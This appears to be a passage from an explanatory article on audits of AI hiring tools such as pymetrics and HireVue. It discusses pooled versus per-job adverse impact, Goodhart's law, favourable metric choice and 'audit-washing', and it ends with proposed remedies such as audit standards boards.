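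Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio of 0.90 is well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 and agrees with the company's own earlier analysis. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. After a correction meant to keep false alarms to about 5 percent of flagged positions, 10.6 percent of the 772 were still flagged. These positions drew many applicants, so they received about 26 percent of all applications from Black candidates.

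Pooling results across jobs can hide such gaps. Suppose two jobs each attract 100 white and 100 Black applicants. One job's model recommends 60 white and 40 Black applicants, and the other's recommends 40 white and 60 Black applicants. Each model has a ratio of 0.67 and fails, but together they recommend half of each group, for a ratio of 1.00.

The 2020 audit and the 2026 study are compatible. Wilson and colleagues checked the test that pymetrics ran before launch, which used past players who had volunteered their race and sex. They warned that these players might not resemble the applicants for a particular job, and they did not audit the checks the company ran after launch. They did not claim that "passed" described actual hiring, and anyone who read it that way was mistaken.

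The later study is also limited because about 60 percent of applicants had no recorded race, and the researchers counted every applicant the models did not recommend as rejected, although employers used the recommendations in different ways. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. Lichtenberg adds that New York City's guidance on its hiring law also appears to tell auditors to pool positions and employers, so a compliant audit could miss the same disparities.

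*Applied and Filtered* (2026) extends this kind of audit beyond the tool. It follows candidates through several stages of recruitment at a public employment agency, because a fair score at one stage doesn't guarantee a fair result at the end.

### Unfavourable audits

In March 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that only three of the nine government algorithms it had audited met its requirements. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* explains that the court used a framework it had already published, covering governance, data and models, privacy, IT controls and ethics. At least two auditors examined each agency. Unlike ORCAA or the Northeastern team, the court did not need the agencies to hire it.

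In an 89-page report in 2020, auditors chosen by Facebook called its approach to civil rights "too reactive and piecemeal". The company's chief operating officer promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them, and nobody could force the company to adopt them. An honest audit can therefore change little if nobody has the power to enforce its recommendations.

### When a target replaces the goal

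Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, because people find ways to improve the number without improving what it was supposed to represent.

One fix in the HireVue audit may not have helped the candidates it affected. About 5 percent of video answers contained too little for the software to score, so a human reviewed them. This happened more often to some ethnic groups than others, mainly because minority candidates gave more very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and then let the algorithm score them, which closed the gap. But the gap was only a possible sign of disadvantage. The affected candidates lost a human reviewer, and ORCAA doesn't report whether they scored better or worse afterwards.

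pymetrics also worked towards a target. Its data scientists searched for a model that predicted well and had a ratio of at least 0.8 among the past players, and they did not release one that failed. A model selected in this way can meet the target and still treat a different set of applicants unequally. The 2026 figures fit this explanation, though they don't prove it, since employers could also ask for changes to the standard process.

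Process criteria have the same problem. At AstraZeneca, several interviewees worried about how much attention went into preparing for the audit. One had to remind the team that the aim was "to do the right thing", not to satisfy the auditors. The German Marshall Fund warns that a standard can also limit how well companies do, because they have little reason to exceed the level an auditor checks.

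### Reporting the favourable result

Someone who can choose among metrics after seeing the results can usually find one that the tool passes. If a tool has an even chance of passing each of five unrelated metrics, it has a 97 percent chance of passing at least one. The chance is lower in practice because real metrics overlap.

The choice of how to group the data works the same way. pymetrics reported pooled results, which were correct and favourable, but the results for single jobs were often worse. There is no evidence that it did this to hide anything, but outsiders could not see the difference until Bommasani and colleagues obtained the underlying data.

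A company can also suppress the whole audit, as some employers did under New York's hiring law, or never order one. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses auditing jobs because a company's lawyers fear discovering a problem it can't fix, since it could then no longer claim ignorance. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded another auditing company, turned down audits when clients demanded to review the findings before publication, though less scrupulous auditors presumably accept such terms.

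### Narrow audits as general approval

Audit-washing often involves no false statements. HireVue quoted its auditors accurately, and they had stated the limits of their work on the first page of their report, but the quotation reached more people than those limits did. Liz O'Sullivan, whose company monitors AI systems for bias, complained to The Markup that turning a thoughtful analysis into marketing material undermined "the legitimacy of the whole field".

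An older case comes from privacy regulation. The Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that have violated people's privacy to commission outside assessments. Chris Hoofnagle, whose research the German Marshall Fund cites, found that success in these assessments bore little relation to good privacy practice. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period. Such assessments compare a company with its own goals rather than an outside standard, much as the AstraZeneca and pymetrics audits did.

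### Proposed remedies

Wilson and colleagues want companies to state their criteria before an audit starts. Stating criteria in advance, as in Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot, makes it harder to switch to a more flattering metric, but it doesn't help if the criteria are poor. pymetrics had documented its criteria in advance, but they didn't cover combinations of race and sex.

Publishing the method allows outsiders to notice such omissions. The Northeastern team released its contract, budget and work plan, and kept the right to publish unfavourable findings after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. But in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues had to redact one section to protect the company's secrets. They didn't tell pymetrics beforehand which tests they would run. This seems the best defence against Goodhart's law, since a company that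 knows the criteria but not the test cases can't prepare for those cases alone.

Other proposals would take the choice of criteria away from the company. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues for bodies like those that govern audits in finance and safety-critical industries. Farley and Lansang (2025) want governments to require audits by professionals who follow established standards under official oversight. Raji, Xu and colleagues, in *Outsider Oversight*, stress that policy must let independent third parties take part. A board could stop companies from picking easy metrics, but if it prescribed one metric for everyone, developers would all have the same target.

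Bommasani and colleagues more specifically recommend measuring adverse impact for each position and giving independent researchers a way to obtain the data. Better rules would not be enough on their own, because only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. For more than half of the positions, neither pymetrics nor an outside auditor could have reliably determined from these records whether there was adverse impact.
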